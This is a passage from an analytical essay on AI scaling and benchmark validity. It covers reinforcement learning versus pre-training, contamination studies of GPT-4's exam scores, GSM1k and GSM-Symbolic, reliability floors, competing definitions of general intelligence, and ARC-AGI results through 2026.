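Researchers still disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or brings out ones it already had. *Slowdown After 2028* discusses two findings from the early reasoning models that suggest it brings out existing abilities. In one, researchers trained ordinary models on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, far too few to teach mathematics from scratch, and got results comparable to full reinforcement learning. In the other, researchers let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt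 succeeded. The models with reasoning training did better when given a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test.

A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose the original model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of ten problems. Training raises the chance to 90 percent on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four. With one try per problem, the original model solves an average of 0.5 problems and the trained model solves 5.4. With a hundred tries per problem, the original will solve nearly all ten, and the trained model only six.

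The finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because some correct answers in a hundred tries will be lucky guesses, especially when the answer is a short number. The finding also matters little to a user who can't tell which of the hundred answers is right. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 5 percent to 90 percent is most of what people mean by learning to do something. *Slowdown After 2028* acknowledges that far more reinforcement learning might create new abilities, as it did in AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without any human games.

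### Did scaling continue, or did something else replace it?

On one reading, nothing essential changed after 2023. Laboratories found that lowering loss was no longer the best use of extra compute, so they used it for reinforcement learning and longer answers, and performance again rose with the logarithm of compute. Both uses fit Sutton's 2019 essay, which named search and learning as the two methods that take advantage of growing computation. Altman's 2025 formula also includes the resources used to run a model as well as those used to train it.

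On the other reading, this is a new claim with an old name. The laws of 2020 and 2022 contain no term for reinforcement learning or for the length of an answer, and did not indicate that either would help. Reinforcement learning of this kind also needs problems with checkable answers, whereas pre-training works on any text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides the history similarly. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) quotes his view that the years from 2020 to 2025 were "the age of scaling" and that the field has since gone "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

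The second reading better describes what people claimed at the time, because the two readings lead to different predictions about GPT-4.5 and o3. Someone who expected ability to follow pre-training scale would have predicted that GPT-4.5 would do better, but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index. The first reading is still right that compute remained the main thing laboratories bought, and that they kept finding good uses for more of it.

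### How developers describe pre-training in 2026

The leading laboratories have not published a figure for how much of a model's ability comes from pre-training, and their chief scientists describe its contribution differently. Pachocki sees later methods as mostly harnessing what pre-training produced, while Kaplan writes that reinforcement learning "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Transformer's article takes a middle position, crediting reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and using computers but saying that the bulk of what models know still comes from pre-training.

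Pre-training has not stopped improving. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, read OpenAI's published losses as rare confirmation of this from a closed laboratory, and the loss has fallen especially fast since February 2026. But OpenAI plotted those losses against its models' release dates, not their compute, so the graph can't show whether the faster fall came from larger runs, better text or better methods.

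Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and a co-author of the 2020 scaling laws, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, notes that people had generally assumed more.

Those Claude models used less than 40 times as much compute as PaLM had four years earlier. Over the four years from GPT-1 to PaLM, compute had risen 30,000-fold. If it had kept growing at even the 4.1-fold annual rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, it would have risen nearly 300-fold by 2026. Under any published scaling law, a 40-fold increase in training compute explains little of the enormous gap in ability between PaLM and a Claude model of 2026. The 40-fold figure covers single training runs,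 so it leaves out failed experiments and the compute used to make training data or answer questions, all of which laboratories have spent heavily on.

The fourth claim is therefore roughly right about the years it was based on. From 2018 to 2023, more parameters, text and compute contributed more to the falling loss than better methods did, and in controlled series scale clearly caused the gains. But scale had this effect through the transformer, and the claim is wrong if it treats scale as sufficient by itself or ties an ability to a parameter count. The claim has fitted the evidence much less well since 2024. Pre-training still supplies most of what a model knows, but better text, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have produced a large part of the progress, though nobody outside the laboratories can say exactly how large.

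## What the benchmark scores measured

Most of the evidence about the abilities of models from 2018 to 2023 comes from benchmark scores. A score counts right answers to particular questions, but people read it as a measure of something broader, such as mathematical reasoning or knowledge of the law. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

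A test of "mathematical reasoning" might include this question: "A shop has 6 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 15 pencils. How many are left?" A model can reach the correct answer, 57, in any of three ways and earn the same mark. It may work through what the story describes. It may have read the question and its answer during training; the presence of test questions or answers in the training data is called contamination. Or it may have learned a shortcut for school problems, such as multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the third.

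Changing the question helps show whether a model remembers the answer, uses the shortcut, or follows the story. If the shop sells 20 pencils, a model that remembers the old answer still gives 57, while the shortcut gives the correct 52. If the original story adds, before the sale, that 4 of the boxes are red, the shortcut gives 68, while a model that follows the story gives the correct 57.

Suppose a model can work out 40 of 100 such questions, and its successor can work out the same 40 but was also trained on the answers to 30 of the others. The score rises from 40 to 70 percent, but the ability the test is named for has not improved. A larger training set includes more of the web, where test questions circulate, so these gains could grow with scale and look like any other scaling curve.

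### GPT-4's exam results

GPT-4's exam results did more than any other scores to persuade people outside the field. OpenAI gave the model dozens of exams written for people and reported how it would have ranked among human test-takers. The table shows some of the results.

| Exam | GPT-3.5, percentile | GPT-4, percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (for American lawyers) | about 10th | about 90th |
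| GRE Verbal (for graduate school) | about 63rd | about 99th |
| SAT Math (for university entrance) | about 70th | about 89th |
| GRE Writing | about 54th | about 54th |
| AP English Literature (for school leavers) | 8th to 22nd | 8th to 22nd |
| AMC 10 (a school mathematics competition) | 10th to 19th | 6th to 12th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | below 5th | below 5th |

A person with the first three results would be a strong student all round, but GPT-4 got 5 of the 25 AMC 10 questions right, which is what guessing among five options would give. Whether it could write programs depended on the test. For Codeforces, OpenAI used ten recent contests of about six problems each and allowed ten attempts per problem. GPT-4 solved nothing in about half of the simulated contests. It solved 67 percent of the short HumanEval programming problems. On LeetCode, a website where programmers practise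 for job interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones.

Exams for people can be short because human abilities tend to be correlated. An examiner can assume that a candidate who handles difficult contract questions can also read a letter from a client. Nobody had established that language models' abilities are correlated in the same way, so a percentile among human test-takers is weaker evidence of GPT-4's other abilities than it is for a person with the same score.

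The bar exam percentile was also probably too high. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 comes out near the 90th percentile on charts from February sittings in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Other comparison groups give lower ranks:

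| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The paper's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the whole exam among those who passed.) VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject the re-estimate. The last two rows depend on assumptions, since Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and inferred its width from New York's pass rate. The objection to the February charts doesn't depend on them. The dispute is over GPT-4's rank, and most of its improvement over GPT-3.5 remains even under the re-estimate. By the same method, GPT-3.5 was at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, 60 percentile points below GPT-4.

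The essay scores, which count for half the marks, are less reliable than the multiple-choice score. Lawyers on the original research team marked the essays by comparing them with sample good answers from Maryland. They did not report using the official marking guides or being trained as examiners, and at first they knew which essays the model had written. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 got 75.6 percent of the questions right, compared with 75.7 percent originally.

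A model's percentile can depend heavily on how the tester writes the prompt. In a further experiment, GPT-4 answered 70.9 percent of questions correctly when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5 percent when given carefully formatted instructions and several solved examples. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates.

Even an undisputed rank would be weak evidence of ability to do legal work. The exam covers general principles, not any particular state's law, and lawyers' daily work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. Martínez adds that people take the exam without books, while GPT-4 was trained on so much text that it is in effect taking an open-book exam.

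### What OpenAI's contamination checks could detect

OpenAI searched GPT-4's pre-training data for exam questions. It removed the spaces and symbols from each question and picked three stretches of 50 characters at random. If any of the three appeared in the data, OpenAI counted the question as seen. It then recalculated the exam score without the seen questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

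The share of seen questions ranged from zero for the bar exam and Codeforces to 39 percent for the law school admission test (LSAT), 73 percent for AP US History and 100 percent for GRE Writing. Removing the seen questions usually changed the score very little, and raised it about as often as it lowered it. On the LSAT, GPT-4 answered 64 percent of the seen questions correctly and 84 percent of the others. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, it did better on the seen questions, with 76 percent correct compared with 60 percent on the rest, but only ten questions were unseen.

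This is decent evidence that GPT-4 did not get its exam results from word-for-word copies of the questions, but it doesn't rule out looser copying. Fifty characters without spaces is about ten English words, so the search would often miss a version of the question with a word changed in every line. It would also miss a translation, or a web page that discusses the answer without quoting the question. OpenAI did not check the post-training data, which it considered too small to contain many exam questions. The comparison also assumes that seen and unseen questions were equally hard. The LSAT result suggests they were not, because seeing a question in training should not make a model worse at it.

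To improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning, OpenAI deliberately included part of the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, in the pre-training text. The training set is separate from the test questions, but OpenAI found that about 1 percent of those had got in as well. GPT-4 then scored 92.0 percent, compared with 57.1 for GPT-3.5. Using a benchmark's training set is legitimate, but OpenAI advised readers to place the score between few-shot prompting and fine-tuning for the benchmark. Some of the 35-point gain therefore came from training on this kind of problem, and nobody has published how much.

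OpenAI accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, the source of many of the reported jumps, in GPT-4's training text. It discovered this during its checks and left the benchmark out of its results. The checks also found matches in the training text for a quarter of the HumanEval problems, though leaving those problems out lowered the score by less than two points.

### Fresh and altered questions

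Outsiders can't search a company's training data, but they can write new questions and check whether a model scores as well on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, using a new set of 1,205 similar problems called GSM1k. The researchers' employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people to write the problems without help from language models and kept the set private.

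The experiment only works if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the team tested both sets on people. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Others tried to pick out one new problem from among four old ones and succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

| Model | Old questions (GSM8K) | New questions (GSM1k) |
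|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest version) | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |

The largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. Nearly every version of the small Phi and Mistral models lost several points, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost almost nothing. On tests of this size, a difference of a point or two could be due to chance. Changing the solved examples in the prompt shrank the gap for Llama-3 8B Instruct from 6.2 points to 2.3.

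Leaked questions explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the old test questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of the text, but the correlation was loose. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but did not assign the questions an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it on reasoning too similar to the benchmark's solutions. Developers can also inflate a score by choosing whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark.

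Mistral's smaller models lost points on the new questions, but its largest did not. Mistral is unlikely to have kept the test questions away from only that model. The better explanation is that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has also seen some of the answers. Even the models with large gaps had done more than memorize answers. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved half of the new problems.

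For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and used a program to generate 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the altered versions. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama-3 8B, and larger for Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral 7B and the Phi-3 models. Changing the names lowered scores slightly, and changing the numbers lowered them more. Adding steps to the problems lowered scores further.

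GSM-Symbolic also stressed how much scores varied across its 50 sets of altered questions. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. This is weaker evidence of fragile reasoning than it seems, because each set had only 100 questions. A model with an 80 percent chance of solving every question, whatever its wording, would be expected to show a gap of about 18 points. It is harder to put down to chance that scores consistently fell from the original questions to the altered ones, although all the models faced the same 100 originals, which may have been slightly easier.

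Performance fell most, by up to 65 percent, when a problem included a clause that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer, like the red boxes in the pencil problem. Showing the models solved examples with similar distractions did not fix this. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and not reasoning logically. The result does show that many models relied on an assumption that holds in school exercises, where every number is usually there to be used. It is less clear that the models did no reasoning at all, because a model that matched only surface patterns should have failed on new numbers too, and GPT-4o hardly did.

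Both experiments used models that companies have since replaced several times. According to tests that Google published in November 2026, the best current models handle altered versions of simple questions about as well as the originals. However, they still sometimes answer the familiar version of a riddle instead of the altered one.

### Tests of general ability

Even a benchmark with no leaked questions and no shortcuts may measure less than its name suggests. Deborah Raji and colleagues made this objection in 2021 to benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of general ability. They argued that any data set is a finite set of tasks that particular people chose for practical reasons, so a higher score shows progress on those tasks rather than in general ability. On this view, MMLU measures how well a model answers four-option exam questions on 57 subjects, and adding a hundred more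 subjects would broaden the test without making it a measure of general ability.

Broad benchmarks can still be useful despite this objection, but people need a reason to think that the questions are typical of the ability being tested, and makers of benchmarks have seldom supplied one. In a 2025 review led by Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Roughly half of the benchmarks were supposed to measure something that had no clear and agreed definition. Only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models, even though a lead of several points on a hundred questions can be luck, as the Apple experiment shows.

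### The ceiling and the floor

A benchmark score usually records one attempt at each question, so it doesn't show whether the model would succeed again on a second attempt or on a slightly different question. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested second attempts with three models from 2024. On two BIG-bench tasks, about causes and logical fallacies, the models got 62 to 70 percent of the answers right at first. When asked to think again, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 changed so many correct answers that their accuracy fell, while GPT-4o mostly kept its answers. On the fallacy questions, both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o rated their confidence at 100 out of 100 every time.

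The Google tests examined this in much stronger models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture or reordering a string of letters. The questions come in 136 families of four, and only details such as names or layout differ within a family. The team ran each of 18 models six times on every question.

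They used these runs to calculate two numbers for each family, a ceiling and a floor. For 16 attempts, four on each version of the question, the ceiling is the chance that at least one succeeds and the floor is the chance that all of them do.

| Model | Single try | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
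| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models solved 96 to 98 percent of problems on a single try, but the share they solved in every one of 16 attempts averaged 86 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-6.2 Astra solved nearly the same share at least once in 16 attempts, so a test that counted any success would barely distinguish them. They differed in how consistently they succeeded, which a company would quickly notice if it ran them unsupervised.

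A model with a 97 percent chance of success on each attempt, independent of the others, would succeed sixteen times in a row only 61 percent of the time. The top models do much better than this because their mistakes are concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some runs.

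Kelly and colleagues chose the questions to expose weaknesses, which limits what the scores show about everyday use. They kept a question only if at least one of several models from earlier in 2026 had failed it. People working without a calculator or other tools got 90.8 percent of the basic versions right on a single try, less than the best models. The team did not measure a human floor. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which the text-only models of 2018 to 2022 could not read at all.

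Models did better on text. In the mathematical and symbolic tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra's floor was 98.3 percent and two Gemini models reached 97.5. Rewording no longer lowered scores much, since the top 12 models did about as well on the variants as on the basic versions. In 8 percent of wrong answers, however, a model missed a changed detail and so solved the well-known form of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Models in 2024 had made similar mistakes when problems included irrelevant clauses. The high floors also depended on letting the models reason at length. When the team reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its floor on mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5 percent to 55.1.

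The tasks that were hard for the models also differed from those that were hard for people. People scored lowest on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was among people's best tasks and a weak one for the models. This is direct evidence against the assumption behind GPT-4's percentiles that a test-taker who passes a hard exam can also do easy tasks.

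### How much of the rise was real

The gains were broad and also appeared on new material, so leaked questions and narrow tests matter less than they would if only scores on old benchmarks had risen. The clearest case is GSM1k, a set of problems that no model had seen, on which GPT-2 solved 0.7 percent and GPT-4 solved 92.3 percent. GPT-4 had trained on similar problems but could not have memorised these.

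OpenAI also machine-translated MMLU into 26 languages, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili. GPT-4 scored higher in 24 of them than the best earlier models had in English, and few if any of the translated questions can have been on the web. Another test used 5,214 real user requests and had no answer key that could have leaked. Human judges who did not know which model had written which answer preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's 70 percent of the time.

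The gains carried over to paid work, though unevenly. In a 2023 field experiment led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School, management consultants who used GPT-4 finished a set of realistic tasks about 25 percent faster than colleagues without it, and did them better. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The experiment shows that GPT-4 helped consultants with some tasks, but it didn't test whether the model could do the job alone.

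Later models have produced results that leaked answers cannot explain. Kelly and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis from November 2026, for which no training text contained a solution. Such results show that language models can do more than repeat their sources. They are weaker evidence about the models of 2023, which were trained differently.

Most of the rise in scores from 2018 to 2023 reflected real ability. On fresh questions, the worst-affected model lost 8 points and the leading ones almost none, while scores had risen by 54 points on MMLU and over 90 on school mathematics. Contamination could change the ranking of models with similar scores, but it could not have produced gains of that size. The larger error was in how people described the improvement. GPT-4 was much better than earlier models at answering exam questions, solving short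 problems and responding to ordinary requests, but its scores did not show that it could practise law, compete as a programmer or get easy things right every time.

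## Whether the gains amounted to general intelligence

Researchers disagree about how to define general intelligence, so the same scores can be strong evidence of it under one definition and almost no evidence under another. GPT-4 passed exams, wrote programs and answered questions in Swahili, and many people would call that general intelligence.

### Three accounts of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and receives rewards, such as a person, a dog or a program. An environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game of chess. They turned the definition into a formula:

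intelligence of agent π = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions 3, 4 and 10 bits long. A specialist that earns full reward in the most complex one and none elsewhere scores about 0.001, while an agent that earns half the reward in each of the two simpler ones scores 0.094. This is why Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward.

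On this account it doesn't matter how a model came by its abilities, so success at translation, arithmetic and programming all counts. But most of the scaling evidence came from single questions with a right answer, while the definition is about acting and adjusting over many steps. Taken literally, the formula gives exams in English almost no weight, because any program that describes an environment containing a human language is very long. A model that passed the bar exam but couldn't learn to alternate between two buttons for a reward would score badly. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. The motivation for the weights is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that motivation.

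François Chollet, then at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by performance alone. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so it's reasonable to expect that person to learn other things too, but a chess program's skill doesn't justify the same expectation. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at tasks that nobody prepared it for. A writer at the publication Transformer needed about 50 hours of supervised practice to learn to drive, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes.

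Chollet judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that standard, GPT-3's high benchmark scores prove little by themselves, because it was trained on 300 billion tokens. Two findings count in favour of scale. Larger GPT-3 models improved more when given a few solved examples, and Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Both are gains in efficiency, though from a very inefficient starting point.

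Chollet also rejected Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. He thinks human minds are general in the same limited way as human bodies, which can climb mountains and play basketball but would fail on Venus. He would therefore compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes his definition but expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

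Psychologists use "general intelligence" for a pattern of correlations. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method, can summarise this pattern with one number per person, which Spearman called g. In human samples, g accounts for about 40 to 50 percent of the variation in scores. The equivalent for language models would be a single number that predicts how well each model does on very different tests. This number would describe how models differ from each other rather than how able they are, so a group of models that are all weak could still have a strong general factor.

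### A common factor in the scores

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in 591 models from a public repository, using 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. One factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation.

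There are more ordinary explanations for this than language models having more general intelligence than humans. Scores on the three tests of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so these were nearly the same test. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability. Models don't get tired, and very long tests measure them reliably, which raises correlations. The factor structure that Ilić and Gignac predicted didn't fit, and they got the 66 percent from a version they adjusted afterwards. They left open whether the models showed intelligence or only achievement, like that of a well-read student.

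Other studies have found a similar pattern. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), that study used only 29 models, the three factors overlapped, and the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the main factor accounts for almost 70 percent, though there may also be two smaller ones. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks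 from different categories.

But scores can share a common factor without any common ability behind them. If companies sold bundles of three unrelated programs, such as a calculator, a chess engine and a dictionary, and richer companies made all three better, then scores in arithmetic, chess and vocabulary would correlate almost perfectly across the bundles. Each program would still be good at only one thing, and the general factor would measure the companies' budgets.

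Language models also differ in budget and age. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations between their scores, because such models differ on almost any task. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tested the effect of release date in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation. It still accounted for 77 percent after he subtracted the part of each score that the release date predicts, so the factor doesn't just reflect newer models being better. However, Krakauer did not subtract the effect of training compute, so the factor could still largely reflect differences in budget. Parameter count correlated with the general factor at only 0.54 in Ilić and Gignac's sample, but this doesn't settle the question, because training compute also depends on the amount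 of training text.

Krakauer also reports that the factor weakened as laboratories began to specialise, from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77 percent for those released in the next six months. Each figure comes from only seven models. He adds that once the general factor is removed, skills trade off against each other, with an average correlation of −0.24 between the leftover scores. That negative correlation is probably an artifact, because removing a factor in which five tests weigh about equally forces the average leftover correlation to about −0.25, even if there is no trade-off between skills.

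*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives better evidence that models have more than one ability. Across hundreds of models, skills such as mathematical reasoning and following instructions benefited from different combinations of size and training text. If all the scores depended on a single ability, the same combination would be best for every skill.

The common factor is some evidence of generality, since a model built to pass one test would not fit the pattern. But it doesn't show that a single ability produces the scores, and it can't show that any such ability is high.

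### Intelligence on a logarithmic scale

Altman's formula, in which intelligence equals the logarithm of resources, requires an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts, as on a thermometer. A ranking of models isn't enough. The online essay *General capability* argues that AI capability has no such scale. Benchmark percentages don't provide one, because a small step in the score can be a large step in ability. Ratings from head-to-head contests do have equal steps, but only in the odds of winning. Someone whose chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50 to 73 and then to 88 percent has made two equal steps in rating, but hasn't gained two equal units of mathematical ability.

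Suppose three models use 10, 100 and 1,000 units of resources, and everyone agrees that each is more intelligent than the last. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 make intelligence the logarithm of resources. Scores of 1, 4 and 9 give the same ranking but make the gain from each tenfold increase in resources grow, while 1, 1.5 and 1.7 make it shrink. The ranking alone gives no reason to prefer one set of scores over another.

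Success rates on many tests follow similar S-shaped curves when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, which is a good reason to use one. Epoch AI uses curves of this kind to relate its capabilities index to benchmark scores. But the equal steps then come from the analyst's choice of curve and benchmarks, and Altman's formula describes test scores. No measurement from 2018 to 2023 could have shown that intelligence itself grows with the logarithm of resources, because nobody had a unit for intelligence.

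### The argument from compression

Supporters of scaling also had an argument that didn't depend on tests. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave it in a 2023 interview that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, quote. He argued that a model can become good at guessing the next token only by grasping "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The argument has roughly these steps:

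1. A model with a lower loss compresses text better.
2. To compress text it has never seen, a model has to find regularities and can't just store passages.
3. The regularities that compress text best are those of the process that produced it, meaning the world and the people who write about it.
4. A model that has captured those regularities understands the world and can apply that understanding to new problems.

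A model's loss measures how well it can compress text. With a suitable code, a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a loss of 4.0 nats per token corresponds to about 5.8 bits, and a loss of 2.4 to about 3.5. It is hard to dispute that a model must learn regularities to compress new text well, but those regularities can be shallow. A model can learn that "boiled" often follows "the kettle had" without learning anything about heat.

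The inference from regularities to the process behind them is less secure. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the planets quite well with a model that stacked circles upon circles and wrongly put the Earth at the centre. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that researchers make the inference by appealing to simplicity. In learning theory, a model that does well on unseen data is simple in a technical sense, and researchers infer that the simplest model must be a simulation of the physical world. But the technical sense concerns how flexibly a type of model can sort data, which has nothing to do with physics.

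Experiments have given mixed results. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the state of the board. This is what we would expect if Sutskever's argument were right. But *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) notes that a later study described this internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", and that there was only weak evidence that the network relied on it to predict legal moves. *Transformer* describes another network that predicted driving directions in New York almost flawlessly, even though its internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes.

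It's also unclear how much understanding of the world a model can get from text. Krakauer and colleagues consider that language might be a nearly complete description of the world, a record of how people think, or a kind of programming language for the network, but they find no conclusive evidence for any of these. Text also contains people's mistakes, and a perfect predictor would reproduce them.

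Sutskever's argument also depends on the model predicting "well enough". A perfect predictor of physics papers might have to know physics, but real models are far from perfect, and much of the fall in their loss may come from spelling, style and common facts. The argument gives a good reason to expect some understanding to appear as loss falls, but no way to determine how much there is at a loss of 1.9.

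### The "sparks" in GPT-4

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, concluded in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 was an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They had tested an early version of the model and, according to Krakauer's summary, showed that it could solve new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. They made up many of the problems themselves, such as drawing a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for technical diagrams.

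Chollet's 2019 distinction between skill and intelligence applies to this claim. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of GPT-4's success came from training on similar problems and how much from reasoning through new ones. They also couldn't repeat the tests on the same version of the model. Later in 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating the depth and breadth of a model's abilities separately. By their ratings, the models of that time were competent at some tasks but not across the full range.

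"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (Bubeck et al., 2023) gave good evidence that GPT-4 was more than a store of memorised answers, and compared it with earlier models such as ChatGPT. But OpenAI hadn't disclosed GPT-4's size or training methods, so these comparisons couldn't show that scale had produced the gains.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published a test along with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule, such as filling every enclosed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no words and assume only what Chollet believes people know from birth, such as that objects persist, along with small numbers and basic geometry. The rules vary so much that memorising old puzzles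 should help little.

Models of the scaling period scored very poorly on the test. In a December 2024 report for the ARC Prize, the competition built around the test, Chollet wrote that GPT-3 had scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o 5 percent four years later. The MMLU score doubled between the same two models, so by his standard scaling had greatly increased their skill but added almost no intelligence.

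Chollet reported that a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 76 percent, and 88 percent with about 170 times as much compute. The organisers then released a harder version of the test, meant to resist systems that win through computation alone. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored only 3 percent on it. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24 percent, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026, with game-like environments in which the solver has to discover what to do. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. The scores from November 2026 come from ARC Prize and from Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the new models.

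| Test | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, early version | December 2024 | 76 to 88% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | leading models | March 2026 | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |
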